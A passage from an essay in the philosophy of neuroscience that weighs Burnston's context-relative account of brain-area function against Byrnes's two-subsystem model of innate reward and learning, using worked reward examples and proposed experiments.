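Burnston replies that context can change what a part does without making its contribution the same as every other part's. His example is area MT of the visual cortex, long known for representing motion. About 94% of its cells also respond to depth, and stimulating the area can change an animal's judgements of depth. Mostly the same cells do both, so researchers can't divide MT into a motion part and a depth part with one function each. But they can say what MT contributes in a given task, and its range of contributions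 differs from that of other visual areas.

Burnston also describes an experiment in which people drove a passenger between shops in a virtual town. When they later recalled which shops were close together, activity in the frontal, parietal and medial temporal areas was synchronised at 1 to 4 cycles per second. When they recalled the order of their visits, much the same areas were synchronised at 7 to 10 cycles per second. He suggests that such rhythms help the same regions take on different functions. However, the researchers also used network measures to propose different roles for the regions.

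The microprocessor is a reason for caution here, because its areas had distinctive rhythms that served no function. Burnston acknowledges that most of the studies he cites are correlational, but he also gives more direct evidence from rats, in which disrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex impaired memory storage.

Burnston's reply defends division of labour in general better than it defends the two-subsystem model. He requires only that parts have different functions within a given context. In the model, the hypothalamus and brainstem judge outcomes, and the cortex and striatum learn, in every context. If a part of the amygdala learned from a teaching signal during feeding but supplied an innate teaching signal during a fight, Burnston could describe its role in each situation, but Byrnes would have to divide it into smaller parts or stop assigning it to the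 learning subsystem.

Burnston also admits that some systems may be too integrated even for his approach. To explain what a part does, researchers may have to include whatever currently influences it, then whatever influenced that, and so on. He thinks experiments have to settle whether this is true of any given system. For the two-subsystem model, this regress is most worrying in the reward.

### When the reward depends on what the animal has learned

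In the button example, the only input to the reward code was which button the program had pressed. In Byrnes's model, the innate circuits that calculate reward also use signals from learned predictors. He accepts that someone may enjoy golf when thinking about it one way and dislike it when thinking about it another way. If so, we can't say how rewarding golf is without describing what that person has learned and is now thinking, and the reward seems to belong to both subsystems.

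Suppose the innate rule for salt is:

reward = sodium need × expected salt

Two rats have the same need for salt, 10, and the same rule, which multiplies that need by the amount of salt they expect. One has learned that a lever predicts salt and expects 0.9 units when the lever appears, while the other expects only 0.1. The first rat's reward is therefore 9 and the second's is 1. A list of innately rewarding events couldn't include the lever, because its value depends on each rat's experience.

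Byrnes could reply that the steering subsystem contains a rule for combining signals and doesn't need a list of rewarding events. The rule, multiplication, is the same in both rats. An experimenter could in principle change either the rule or the expected salt without changing the other. The two parts would therefore still be distinct in Woodward's sense, even though the reward on any occasion depends on both.

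The innate circuits still need signals of their own to correct the predictors, but these signals don't have to be strong. Suppose a circuit's teaching signal is a blend of an innate signal and the predictor's own output, with the innate signal's share written as w:

teaching signal = w × innate signal + (1 − w) × prediction

The predictor's error is then w × (innate signal − prediction). If w is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the prediction closes 5% of the remaining gap on each trial. It takes about 14 trials to halve the gap, but the prediction still ends up at the innate signal. A small but independent innate contribution can therefore determine what the predictor eventually learns.

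However, the innate signal may come partly from other learned predictions, as when someone laughs at a memory. If those predictions depend on still others, the innate contribution remains meaningful only if the chain eventually reaches a signal that learning can't freely alter, such as taste, pain or blood chemistry. If predictions could satisfy the innate rule just by matching one another, the steering subsystem would have little control over what the animal came to want.

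The reply also limits how much of an animal's behaviour the model can explain. Even with a complete description of the innate rules, we couldn't work out what an adult animal finds rewarding without knowing its learning history. That history may matter little for drives such as thirst, but it could explain most of what makes pride or shame rewarding or unpleasant. In that case, calling the reward innate would explain only how the brain combines signals whose content comes from learning.

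The rule's inputs also have meaning only after training. Replacing the salt predictor with an untrained one would leave the rule unchanged but give it meaningless input at first. The parts could be changed separately, but they would have to operate together for a while before they worked properly again.

### Observations that would count against separate roles

The model would face a serious problem if the innate circuits turned out to have learned their rules. To test this, researchers could raise rats with different experiences of food and danger, then give identical patterns of input to slices of their brain tissue that contain the same hypothalamic circuit but none of the cortex, striatum or amygdala. Byrnes already allows for a few adjustable quantities, so a stronger response after repeated hunger wouldn't refute him. But if the slices had acquired many different responses, each suited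 to what that rat had learned, they would show the kind of learning he reserves for the learning subsystem.

It would be just as damaging to find the opposite, that striatal or cortical cells can by themselves assign a value to an outcome the animal has never experienced, and use that value to train other cells. The learning subsystem would then contain an innate standard of its own. To show this, researchers would have to block teaching signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem to these cells while keeping the animal awake and able to sense the outcome.

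Woodward's test suggests a third observation, in which researchers change how synapses in the striatum learn and check whether the hypothalamus still responds the same way to a fixed set of inputs. They could then change a hypothalamic circuit and test how the striatum responds to a fixed teaching signal. If each change always altered the other part's rule, and a shared chemical supply or general damage didn't explain this, the case for two parts with separate rules would be weak.

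Burnston's regress could also turn out to be real. Researchers might try to predict the teaching signal from the animal's bodily state and the predictors known to contact the innate circuit. If these inputs were enough, adding recordings from the rest of the cortex shouldn't improve the prediction. Improvement alone wouldn't refute the model, because other cortical areas may be correlated with the known inputs. The researchers would have to disturb those areas while holding the known inputs constant. If the teaching signal still changed, and kept changing as they held each newly discovered input constant too, they couldn't state a rule for the reward separately from the learner.
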